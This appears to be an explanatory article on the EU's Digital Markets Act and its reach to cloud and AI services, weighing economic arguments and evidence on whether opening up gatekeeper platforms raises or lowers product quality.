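# Pro-competitive regulation of AI platforms and its effects on quality

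## What the Digital Markets Act requires and how far it reaches AI

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that places ongoing duties on the largest digital platforms so that other companies can compete with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces it. On 8 December 2026 the Commission applied the law to cloud computing for the first time, covering Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the EU's two largest sellers of rented computing power and related software.

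Suppose a travel company runs its booking system and customer-service chatbot on AWS. Moving to another cloud is hard, partly because the company's software relies on features specific to AWS. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026), Amazon will have to let customers take their data out continuously and in real time, and it may not hinder them from switching between the software services available through its cloud. Amazon then has a reason to improve AWS, because unhappy customers can leave. It also has a reason to spend less on AWS, because customers who can leave easily will not pay as much, which makes it harder to recover the cost of improvements.

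Supporters of rules like the DMA expect them to improve products, while critics expect them to make products worse. Others think the result depends on whether the rules make customers quicker to leave over price or over quality. This disagreement matters especially for model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, because they spend heavily on training a model before it earns anything.

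### Rules in advance and cases after the fact

Under ordinary competition law, an authority that suspects a dominant company of abusing its position investigates the company's conduct and has to show why that conduct harms competition. The DMA instead contains ex-ante rules, which bind a company in advance, without proof in each case that its conduct did harm.

A dispute about chatbots on WhatsApp illustrates the older method. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, adopted a policy that shut other companies' AI assistants out of the app. The Commission announced an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta further charges in April 2026. In June it ordered Meta to give rival chatbots free access until the investigation ends, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The Commission thus took about six months to issue a provisional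 order on one policy of one company, while the DMA gives a newly designated company six months to comply with all the duties that apply to its service.

The comparison makes the DMA look slightly better than it is. The six months start only at designation, and the Commission took more than a year to reach that point for the two clouds. A list of duties also covers only conduct that lawmakers anticipated. WhatsApp was already under the DMA, and Meta already had to let other messaging services exchange messages with it, yet the Commission turned to competition law when Meta excluded chatbot makers. In its first formal evaluation of the DMA, the *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission argued that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken much longer to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. The claim about speed is plausible, but the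 Commission was evaluating its own work, and the review contains no figures for the comparison.

The review defines the DMA's two main aims, contestability and fairness. Contestability is the ability of other companies to overcome barriers to entry and growth and to challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Fairness means that a gatekeeper should not use its position to take a disproportionate advantage from the businesses that depend on its platform. The Commission expects better quality to follow from these aims, reasoning that markets that lack contestability and fairness are likely to suffer in price, quality, choice and innovation.

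The EU is the best-documented case, but the United Kingdom and Japan also passed laws regulating digital platforms in 2024. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for that company alone, whereas the DMA applies one list of rules to every company it designates. Japan's law covers smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It is narrower than the DMA, which also covers cloud computing and virtual assistants.

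### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The DMA binds only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Each designation covers a particular service, which must be one of the law's core platform services: search engines, operating systems, web browsers, social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging apps, online advertising, virtual assistants, cloud computing, and intermediaries such as marketplaces and app stores. In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) with 23 designated services. Amazon, for example, was designated for its marketplace and its advertising business, but the duties did not apply to AWS until December.

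Most designations are based on numerical thresholds. According to Kirkwood, a company passes the size test if it had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Its service counts as an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and 10,000 business users a year. If the service has kept up those numbers for three financial years, its position counts as entrenched. A company that crosses the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it.

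The Commission can decline to designate a service that meets the thresholds. During 2025 companies notified it of several such services, and it decided that they were not important gateways. A service can also lose its designation, as Facebook Marketplace did in April 2025 when its numbers no longer met the thresholds.

The Commission can also take a qualitative route for services that matter more than their user counts suggest. It opens a market investigation and applies the same three tests without the fixed figures: whether the company has a significant impact on the EU market, whether its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and whether its position is entrenched and durable. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a press release on the cloud cases, lists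 factors including the number of users, the cost of switching, the company's presence at several levels of the supply chain, and network effects, where a service becomes more useful to each user as others join. This route gives the Commission a good deal of discretion, which is probably its most important feature for AI, because the fixed thresholds may be a bad fit for a fast-growing service with an unusual kind of customer.

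### What a gatekeeper has to do

One group of duties forbids gatekeepers from favouring their own products on their own platforms. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had broken this rule because Google Search ranked Google's own shopping comparison, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than other companies' services.

Another group of rules requires interoperability, meaning that a gatekeeper has to open certain technical functions to rivals so that their products can use what its own product uses. Apple now takes formal requests from app developers who want to use functions of the iPhone's operating system, and as a result outside apps can set off an alarm or send an emergency text message while the phone is switched off. Other companies can also run their own app stores on the iPhone, which Apple did not allow before.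 The rules cover messaging too, and BirdyChat, from a small European company, was one of the first services to exchange messages with WhatsApp.

Several duties deal with data. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from its different services, and the Commission reports that a significant share of users refuse. Users can export their data, such as their Amazon purchase history or Facebook posts, or transfer it to another company. Advertisers have a right to see the prices and performance of their advertisements. Google must share search data with rival search engines, on terms that the Commission made binding in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

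The remaining duties make it easier to switch services or to use a rival service alongside the current one. Phone users get a choice screen, a menu for picking a browser or search engine, and they can delete preinstalled apps. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, smaller browsers and search engines such as Aloha, Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo gained users after the screens appeared.

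The Act's duties are general and open to interpretation, since "effective" access to a phone's operating system can mean many things. The Commission therefore discusses them at length with each gatekeeper. If that is not enough, it can issue a specification decision, which is a binding decision on how a named gatekeeper must carry out a duty. By April 2026 it had opened four such proceedings. The two about Apple were finished, and the two about Google had begun that January. One of the Google proceedings concerned the terms on which rival AI assistants can use the features of Android phones. The Commission can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches. It had opened seven non-compliance cases by the time of the review. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple changed its conduct, and four were still open.

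None of these duties caps what a gatekeeper charges the public. Amazon, for example, may set any price for an hour of computing. The law comes closest to setting prices in its rules on access for rivals. A gatekeeper must provide interoperability with its operating system free of charge and offer search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The duties can affect consumer prices only through competition. For example, Booking.com may no longer stop hotels from offering better deals on their own websites, and the Commission says this has lowered prices.

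The DMA leaves a company free to charge more for a better product. When a regulator instead fixes the price of a service, the company can protect its profit by lowering the service's quality, a danger economists have long studied. If the DMA does lower quality, it must do so less directly, for example by shrinking the margin (the price minus the cost of serving one more unit) that a company can expect to earn on an improvement, or by letting rivals use the improvement without having paid for it.

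### What quality means for an AI service

Quality here means everything except price that users value in a service. For an AI service at least six things belong under it.

Capability, the most obvious aspect of quality, is which tasks the model can do and how hard they can be. Reliability is how often the model succeeds at tasks it can do in principle, and whether the service is running when somebody needs it. Speed is how long the user waits for an answer. Slow answers are a nuisance in conversation and can be a serious problem when a program makes thousands of requests in a row. Features are what the provider builds around the model, such as voice, memory of earlier conversations, or the ability to act inside other apps. Privacy covers what data the provider keeps and whether it trains later models on that data. Safety includes refusing to help with dangerous requests and resisting outsiders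 who try to trick the assistant into acting against its user.

These six parts of quality do not all improve together. A larger model is usually more capable but slower. An assistant that can read a user's messages and calendar is more useful than one that can't, but it exposes more of the user's information if something goes wrong. A duty to open a phone's functions to every assistant could therefore add features and weaken privacy at the same time, and people who say that the DMA "raises" or "lowers" quality may have different parts of quality in mind. Spending also affects the six differently. Capability depends on very large sums spent before launch, while speed depends more on how much computing power a provider is willing to give each request after launch.

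The Commission has not measured the DMA's effects on quality, for AI or for other services. The evidence in its review is mostly about entry and choice. Some browsers have gained users, more than 40 companies have used the new tools for moving data, and new app stores have appeared. These are reasonable signs of contestability, but they do not show whether the iPhone or Google Search has become better or worse for the people who use it. The Commission concedes that users may notice "less seamless integration" between a gatekeeper's services, and it expects the inconvenience to fade as people get used to the new options. It does not yet have "a structured assessment of the DMA's impact", and the review lists developing one as a future task.

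### Where AI stands under the law

In its review, published on 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised", so AI did not become a core platform service. The full set of duties had applied for only about two years, and the Commission thought it too early for new legislation.

The Commission received over 450 contributions to its consultation, and AI and cloud computing drew the most comment. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, describes three views on AI. Some respondents thought the DMA already covers AI built into a gatekeeper's services and only needs strict enforcement. Others wanted generative AI added by name to the DMA's list of core platform services, so that the bans on self-preferencing and the data-sharing duties would clearly apply. A smaller group opposed regulating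 AI services because they considered it premature.

The Commission's position is closest to the view that existing law is sufficient, though it has not ruled out changes. If an AI tool is an integral part of a designated service, the duties on that service already cover it. An assistant that Google builds into Google Search, for instance, comes under the rules for Google Search. In its regular talks with gatekeepers, the Commission has also raised whether users can easily change a default AI assistant and how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies when a company trains its models.

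Standalone AI services are harder to bring under the DMA. ChatGPT and Claude are not features of a search engine or operating system, and their makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not among the seven gatekeepers. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group critical of the DMA, points out in a white paper that the Commission cannot designate a company for its AI alone, however large the company becomes, unless the product fits a type of service already on the list. ICLE names search engines, browsers and virtual assistants as candidates. Legal scholars disagree on whether a generous reading of these categories is enough or whether lawmakers have to amend the DMA.

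AI services seem to fit most naturally in the "virtual assistant" category. Lawmakers put it on the list before ChatGPT existed, and the Commission had never used it at the time of the review. In the review, the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services need to be designated as virtual assistants and whether it should update the Act's duties for AI. It can make some of these updates without a new law.

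In June 2026, large technology companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people use their AI assistants, including those of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026). The Commission needs these figures to apply the Act's thresholds. It has not designated any assistant so far.

The threshold of 10,000 business users a year may be more difficult than the one for ordinary users, because it is not obvious who the business users of a chatbot are. A shop that takes orders through the assistant would presumably count. A software company that buys access to the same model to build a separate product is a customer of the model provider, but it does not reach its own customers through the assistant. The three-year condition is also awkward for products that have grown this fast. If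 a chatbot does not meet the thresholds, the Commission can still use the qualitative route, and the cloud cases have just shown that it is willing to do so.

Those cases began on 18 November 2025 with three market investigations, covering AWS, Azure, and whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. The DMA's list of services had included cloud computing from the start, but no cloud service had been designated. Cloud providers sell mostly to businesses under large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. As a result, even the market leaders stayed below the user thresholds, although AWS has about 28% of the world market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%.

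In June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it intended to designate their cloud services, and it did so on 8 December. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two companies have led the market for nearly two decades, and proprietary technical features make it difficult for their customers to leave. The Commission had also provisionally found in June that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand created by AI inside their own ecosystems. In December it added that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing their position.

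The decision puts no duties on model providers for their models, but it does cover cloud platforms where many businesses buy and run AI. It could therefore matter to a provider whose models compete with the cloud owner's own. How much is unclear because, as Kirkwood notes, few of the DMA's duties were written with cloud computing in mind. An investigation into that problem is still open, with a result due in May 2027, and could lead the Commission to change the duties. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*, reported on the day of the decision that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, had said the interoperability duty could extend to cloud services and that more investigations into AI and cloud were coming. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that Amazon will go to court and that Microsoft objects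 to the omission of Google Cloud.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law about content and the risks that large services pose to society. The DSA is easy to confuse with the Digital Markets Act because both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission enforces both against the largest services. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the new duties are to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' health and elections. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the designation does not require it to open anything to competitors.

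The DSA designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued as early as 2023 that a chatbot with web access meets the DSA's definition of a search engine, a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The DMA also covers search engines, so a similar argument could be made under it. The Commission would still have to make a separate decision and show that ChatGPT is a durable gateway between businesses and their customers, which the DSA does not require.

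## The view that opening up gatekeepers raises quality

The European Commission expects contestable markets to produce better products because it believes that a company without serious challengers has little reason to improve. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets out this reasoning in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the law. They describe some platform companies as extremely difficult to challenge, "irrespective of how innovative and efficient" a newcomer may be. Recital 32 adds that weak contestability "reduces the incentives to innovate and improve products and services". This applies to challengers as well as gatekeepers, since a challenger that cannot reach users has little reason to invest either. In explaining its 2026 review, the Commission stated that competition under the DMA was already "translating into better services".

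*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), published in July by Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, applies this argument to AI assistants. It defends the Commission's plan to make Google open Android phones to rival assistants. The plan became binding on 16 July, according to PPC Land (2026).

### From an open route to a better product

Scott Morton starts from the fact that most people carry one phone, and nearly all phones in Europe run Apple's iOS or Google's Android. An assistant therefore reaches its users through a system owned by Apple or Google, which each have their own assistant. On Android, holding down the home button opens Google's tools, including its assistant Gemini, which can then see what is on the screen. Only one assistant at a time can search the data a user's apps keep on the phone, and only Gemini can use Android's built-in channels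 to carry out tasks inside those apps. A rival with a better model may still be a worse assistant because it cannot find the email the user is asking about. Google can therefore have the most popular assistant without making the best one.

The disadvantage can grow over time because providers learn from how people use their products. Scott Morton cites web search as a precedent. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive agreements, including one under which it paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches on Apple devices. The court concluded that rival search engines had lost the queries they needed to improve. Google would have come out ahead in a later comparison of search engines, but partly because it had shut out its rivals.

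Scott Morton expects equal access to encourage investment in new assistants. If a new assistant can count on the same Android functions as Gemini, it can hope to win a larger market, which raises the expected return on every euro spent improving it. Google then has to improve Gemini or lose users. She thinks Apple would feel the pressure too, because a good choice of assistants on Android could reduce its market share in Europe. European Commission staff make a similar prediction in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) that accompanied the review, writing that "increased competitive pressure should further incentivise gatekeepers to innovate themselves". Officials do not have to judge quality for this to work. As Scott Morton puts it, the regulation "does not specify product features, pick winners or impose prices".

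Scott Morton's claim that assistants need access to the phone is convincing for tasks such as answering a message or changing a booking, which rivals can hardly do without it. It is less convincing for assistants in general, since ChatGPT already has a very large audience in the EU although OpenAI has no phone operating system. She concedes that competition among AI services is arguably stronger now than it was in search when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. Her case for acting early therefore depends on a forecast that the market could tip towards Google, as search did, before an antitrust case ended.

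Her prediction that the Android rules will draw ambitious founders to Europe is weaker. European companies receive 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American companies, and the rules protect a San Francisco company's access to European users as much as a Paris company's.

Jan Blockx, a competition law scholar at the University of Antwerp, argues that app and device makers with full use of Android and iOS have less reason to build for a new operating system, according to PPC Land's *DMA gains Firefox 6 million EU users but leaves Google 90 dominant* (2026). Economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole described a similar risk in 1990 for utilities that have to share their networks. If Blockx is right, the duty could improve assistants while protecting Android and iOS from new competitors.

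### What an incumbent gains from a better product

Economists have long asked whether an incumbent that faces no competitive threat invests less. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, treats the incentive to innovate as the profit a company earns if it invests minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, had used this comparison to argue that a monopolist safe from entry gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry would. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

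Suppose an incumbent earns 80 from its current product, and a better product would earn 100 but cost 50 to develop. The incumbent would not develop it, because replacing the current product would add only 20 to its earnings. A challenger has no existing earnings to lose, so it would make a profit of 50. But if the incumbent controls access to users, it can block the only company that would profit from developing the better product.

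In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied that an incumbent may have more to lose than a challenger has to win. In their model, the incumbent knows that if it does not develop the product, the challenger will. Suppose the two companies would then compete, with the challenger earning 60 from the new product and the incumbent 15 from the old one. The incumbent would earn 100 as the only seller, so developing the product first is worth 85 to it, while the challenger would pay at most 60. If only one of them can have the invention, for instance because of a patent, the incumbent outbids the challenger. It will do so whenever a single seller earns more than two competing sellers earn together, here 100 against 75.

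| Company and situation | Profit without the invention | Profit with it | Gain | Worth a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, no challenger able to enter | 80 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Challenger that takes the whole market | 0 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Incumbent that would otherwise face the challenger | 15 | 100 | 85 | Yes |
| Challenger that still competes with the old product | 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes |

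This reply weakens the case for opening up gatekeepers less than it may seem to. The incumbent's gain rises from 20 to 85 only because a challenger could enter, and it falls back to 20 if the route to users closes. A credible threat of entry leads to investment in both cases, though the two accounts differ on who invests.

But Gilbert and Newbery also showed that an incumbent may patent an invention just to keep it from others and then leave it unused. That danger seems smaller in AI, where several companies can train comparable models at the same time and no single patent would stop them. Jennifer Reinganum added in 1983 that when the timing of a major invention is uncertain, the incumbent again invests less than the challenger, because its own success would end its existing profits sooner.

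The weakest assumption in the example is that the challenger earns 100, because a rule that lets one challenger reach users lets others reach them too. If three companies launch similar products and each earns 40, none recovers the 50 it spent, and companies that foresee this will not invest.

*Competition and Innovation* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2005) combines the two forces in one model. Companies with equally good technology innovate to get ahead of each other, and more competition pushes them to innovate more because it cuts what they earn while level. A company that has fallen behind innovates less, because more competition cuts what it would earn by catching up. More competition therefore raises innovation where competition is weak, since most industries in the model are then level, but lowers it where competition is already intense, since most then have a leader and a laggard.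 A graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed in London, using data from 1973 to 1994. They counted each company's US patents, giving more weight to patents that were often cited later, and treated thin profit margins in an industry as a sign of strong competition. To separate cause from effect, they used policy changes that had altered competition, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the EU's single market programme. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

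Later researchers did not always find this pattern. Juan Correa reanalysed the same data in 2012 and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, around the time the United States created a specialised court for patent appeals. He found no relationship after that. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers.

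Even if the upside-down U is right, it is only a rough guide to digital markets. A market where one company has about 90% of users, as Google does in European search, is probably on the rising side, where more competition helps. The market for AI models has several close rivals and is harder to place on the curve. Patents in British industry decades ago are also a weak proxy for the quality of a browser or an assistant.

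### Whether users have moved

Opening up gatekeepers does nothing for quality unless some users switch to competitors. Large platforms have long argued that users were already free to switch. According to Platform Papers' *Is Competition Really Only One Click Away?*, they usually say that people could reach a competitor with a single click but stay with the big services because these are better. Choice screens are a good test of this claim because they do little more than show people the alternatives and let them pick one with a click.

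Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. The two groups had followed broadly similar trends until choice screens appeared in the EU in March 2024, so the researchers treat the gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the screens. From the fifteenth month on, Firefox had an estimated 113% more daily users on iPhones in the EU than it would have had without the screens, 12% more on Android and 26% more on phones overall.

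The difference between the two systems probably comes from how Apple and Google introduced the screens. Apple showed one to existing iPhone owners when they opened its Safari browser. It later showed a second screen, without the "Not Now" button, to those who still had Safari as their default. Google showed the screen mainly to people setting up new phones. The researchers roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android owners who did see the screen.

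This is good evidence that defaults were keeping some people from a browser they were willing to use. But it covers only Firefox, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, supplied the data and employs two of the seven authors. The striking iPhone figure also starts from a small base. Over the four years, Firefox averaged about 0.9 million daily users on iPhones in the EU and 3.9 million on Android, so the overall gain is on the order of a million daily users.

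In July 2026, PPC Land reported a larger number in its article on Blockx's University of Antwerp paper, saying that choice screens had brought Firefox an estimated six million additional users. Blockx took his browser evidence from Akesson and colleagues, whose study contains no such figure. The number matches one in Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, which counts how many times people have picked Firefox on a choice screen. Those selections may include people who already used Firefox or who stopped using it soon afterwards.

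Six million selections is also small relative to the number of devices the screens reached. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Alphabet's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, Google reported that its choice screens had reached 472 million devices by the end of May 2025. Even if every Firefox selection had been made on one of Google's screens, that would be about one selection for every eighty devices.

Other small browsers have also reported growth. Within weeks of the first screens, Aloha announced a 250% increase in new users and Opera a 164% increase in new iPhone users in the EU. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how many people tried the browsers, not how many kept using them.

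The evidence outside browsers is less encouraging. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, warns that people have misread a study of an earlier Android choice screen as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share. Akesson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pape and Rossi, who found little sign that rival map services gained traffic after the DMA led Google to change the map results in its search engine.

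Switching between browsers is not yet evidence that any browser has improved. A person who leaves Safari for Firefox may prefer Firefox's privacy settings or may just recognize the name. Mozilla reports that retention is five times higher among people who choose Firefox on a choice screen, which suggests that many of them are content. But Apple now also puts a browser newly downloaded from that screen in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, so people may be staying with Firefox out of inertia, as they once did with Safari.

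For quality to rise in the way the Commission expects, Mozilla would have to use its gain in users to build a better browser, and Apple and Google would have to improve theirs in response. There is little evidence on whether this happens. *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact*, by de Streel, Monti and Feasey, draws on interviews with gatekeepers and business users and concludes that the public evidence for evaluating the law is "scant". Comparing the EU with other countries worked for measuring usage, but it would be a poor way to detect better quality. Apple and Google develop their browsers for the whole world, so an improvement prompted by European competition would probably reach the comparison countries too.

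The closest evidence on quality concerns new features. Apple received 102 requests from outside developers for access to device functions between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22 of them. Microsoft had released seven solutions. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released nothing in response. Apple improved other companies' apps by opening its alarm and emergency-text functions, but these improvements are small compared with what Scott Morton expects from AI assistants. Google has until August 2027 to open most of the Android functions that those assistants need.

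## The view that the same rules lower quality

Critics of the DMA argue that companies spend money on developing better products because they expect to earn it back from their margins. In the critics' view, the DMA cuts those margins or makes gatekeepers share their improvements with rivals, so gatekeepers invest less. If rivals do not invest enough to make up the difference, users end up with worse products than they would otherwise have had.

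In its submission to the Commission's review, Apple (2025) made this case and asked the EU to repeal the DMA. Teece and Kahwaty (2023) raised the same worry in *Is the Digital Markets Act the Cure for Europe's Platform Ills?*, before any gatekeeper had to comply. They argue that the DMA favours static competition, in which companies compete over existing products, at the expense of dynamic competition, in which they compete to replace those products with better ones. They think the loss could be large because an innovation benefits many people besides the company that made it.

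### When an improvement pays

Suppose for now that a company's price stays fixed. An improvement then pays only through the customers it attracts or keeps, each of whom brings in the margin. The company goes on improving its product until

margin × extra customers = cost of the improvement.

In *Price Regulation and Quality*, Weisman (2002) derives this condition for a company whose price a regulator has capped. In his model, the number of extra customers depends on how much the investment raises quality and how many customers respond to the higher quality.

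Later improvements usually win fewer customers than earlier ones. In the following example, each improvement costs 800 euros.

| Improvement | Extra customers | Earnings at a margin of €10 | Earnings at a margin of €6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | €2,000 | €1,200 |
| Second | 140 | €1,400 | €840 |
| Third | 100 | €1,000 | €600 |
| Fourth | 60 | €600 | €360 |

At a margin of 10 euros per customer the company makes three improvements, and at 6 euros it makes two. The third improvement wins 100 customers, so it earns 1,000 euros at the higher margin but only 600 at the lower one, which doesn't cover its cost. The product still improves at the lower margin, but less than it would have at the higher one.

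The critics are right that the margin matters, but the number of customers at stake matters as much. If customers can hardly leave, an improvement may win or keep only 30 of them, which brings in just 600 euros at a margin of 20 euros each. Suppose a rule cuts the company's margin to 6 euros but raises the number of customers at stake to 150. The improvement now brings in 900 euros, which is enough for the company to make it. A lower margin therefore reduces quality only if the number of customers at stake does not rise enough to offset it.

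### Profit as a source of money

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic defence of high margins in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that large companies with some protection from competition drive much of economic progress, because the hope of temporary monopoly profits leads them to take on risky projects and their existing profits help to pay for those projects.

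AI companies do not seem to need large profits of their own to finance new models. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* notes that newcomers have attracted "unprecedented levels of investment" from outside. But those investors expect a return, so a rule that lowered future margins could still discourage them. Gatekeepers' profits also pay for some of their rivals' work. In April 2026 CNBC reported that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's.

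### How much the DMA cuts margins

Apple says that the DMA reduces its return on the App Store. Developers can use Apple's tools and reach customers through the store, then direct them to pay on an outside website and avoid Apple's fees. Apple says that the Commission's reading of this rule "defeats Apple's incentives to continue to innovate". It makes a similar complaint about having to provide interoperability free of charge, even to direct competitors. In an earlier version of their study, *Is the Proposed Digital Markets Act the Cure for Europe's Platform Ills?* (2021), Teece and Kahwaty made a similar argument about duties to share data, which may let rivals profit from an investment without bearing its cost.

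These duties lower some margins, but the effect on quality is limited because gatekeepers can still charge the public more for a better product and they develop most of their products for the whole world. If 25 of the 100 customers won by the third improvement in the table live in the EU, and the margin falls from 10 to 6 euros only there, the improvement still earns 900 euros and is worth making. The effect would grow if other countries adopted rules that cut margins in the same way.

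Good quality in one market may also raise a company's profits in a neighbouring one. Weisman's example is the American local telephone company. Regulators capped the price of its local service, but it also sold long-distance, mobile and internet services. Poor local service would have damaged its reputation with customers who could easily buy those other services elsewhere. Weisman shows that the more the company can sell in related markets, the more it invests in the quality of the capped service.

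Apple is in a similar position, since a good App Store helps sell iPhones. In its submission, Apple calls itself "still principally a hardware company". Lower App Store fees are therefore less likely to make Apple neglect the store, although they could still discourage improvements that do little for phone sales.

### How much quality a monopolist chooses

The company in the example has so far kept its price fixed, but a monopolist can also raise its price when its product improves. It then has to judge how much the improvement is worth to its customers. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributes the resulting market failure to the limited information in prices. A company can learn from a price increase how much the improvement is worth to marginal customers, who were close to leaving, but not how much it is worth to those who would have stayed at a higher price anyway.

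Suppose an assistant has 1,000 subscribers and its maker could improve its reliability for 5,000 euros. The improvement is worth 8 euros to the average subscriber, or 8,000 euros in total, which is more than it would cost. People who use the assistant all day value the improvement highly, but marginal subscribers, who open it once a week, would pay only 3 euros more. The maker can therefore raise the price by only 3 euros without losing anyone. That would bring in 3,000 euros, less than the cost of the improvement, so the maker leaves the assistant as it is.

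The opposite can happen with a striking new feature. If marginal subscribers would pay 8 euros more for it but the average subscriber values it at only 3, a maker with 1,000 subscribers can raise its price by 8 euros and earn 8,000 more. It will therefore spend 5,000 euros on a feature worth only 3,000 to its subscribers, most of whom will pay more for something they hardly wanted. This comparison holds the number of subscribers fixed. A monopolist usually also serves too few people, which complicates the overall result.

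Spence's argument weakens the final step in the critics' case. A monopolist may already be spending too little or too much on quality, so a fall in that spending need not leave users worse off. But critics can also use Spence's argument, because a DMA duty will not necessarily move quality in the right direction.

### What price caps did to quality

A price cap makes the problem worse where quality is already too low. If a regulator forbids the assistant's maker to raise its price, the maker cannot collect even the 3 euros that its marginal subscribers would have paid, and it can recover the 5,000 euros only from new subscribers. Weisman shows that tightening a cap reduces investment in quality unless the lower price makes customers much more responsive to quality.

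Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation might have advantages here. Under that system the regulator lets a company earn a set percentage on the capital it invests, so a telephone company that installs better equipment may earn more. But a company that can pass its costs on to customers has little reason to keep those costs down, and American states began moving away from the system in the 1980s.

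US state regulators replaced rate-of-return regulation with price caps and other schemes that let telephone companies keep more of what they saved. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, found that between 1991 and 2002 companies under the new schemes installed lines faster, received fewer fault reports and had more satisfied customers. They also met fewer of their installation commitments and took longer to resolve reported faults. Sappington (2003), in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality*, found similarly mixed results in the wider research. Weisman, whose model predicts lower investment in quality under a tighter cap, wrote that there was little or no evidence that price regulation had worsened service.

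Regulators may have prevented some of the damage by setting quality standards alongside the caps. Sappington's *Regulating Service Quality* (2005) surveys how regulators of electricity, telephone and water companies maintain quality, commonly through minimum standards, rewards for good service and penalties for bad service. For example, New York's 1995 plan for its main telephone company set targets for how quickly it restored interrupted service and how long callers waited to speak to someone. The company missed its targets, and the state fined it $46.1 million in 1996. UKRN's *Regulating for Quality of Service* (2015) compares British regulators' approaches in telecommunications, rail, energy and water.

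The effect of a penalty depends on its design. Weisman shows that taking a share of a company's revenue when it misses a target can discourage improvements, because the company bears the whole cost of an improvement and keeps only part of the revenue it brings. Idaho and Oregon made telephone companies share revenue with their customers, and both states abandoned the practice after problems with service quality. The evidence from two states is limited, but it fits Apple's claim that a company invests less when it keeps less of the proceeds.

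The theory of price caps applies most directly to the access that gatekeepers must give their rivals, since free interoperability amounts to a price cap of zero. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Quality of Service* warns that a company has an especially strong reason to offer poor service when it sells access to competitors, because doing so both saves money and weakens those competitors. This suggests that free access needs firm quality standards. Article 13 of the DMA forbids gatekeepers to degrade their services for people who use their rights under the law. But some respondents to the Commission's consultation complained that gatekeepers were complying only formally, according to the European Commission staff document.

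### Whether rivals make up the difference

Even if gatekeepers invest less, overall quality falls only if other companies do not invest enough to make up for it. ICLE's account of AI makes this part of the critics' case harder to defend. ICLE describes a market in which many new companies have raised money and found customers, and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far less likely to rise if the old platforms could have carried their dominance over into AI. Well-funded companies like these could replace some of the investment that a gatekeeper gave up.

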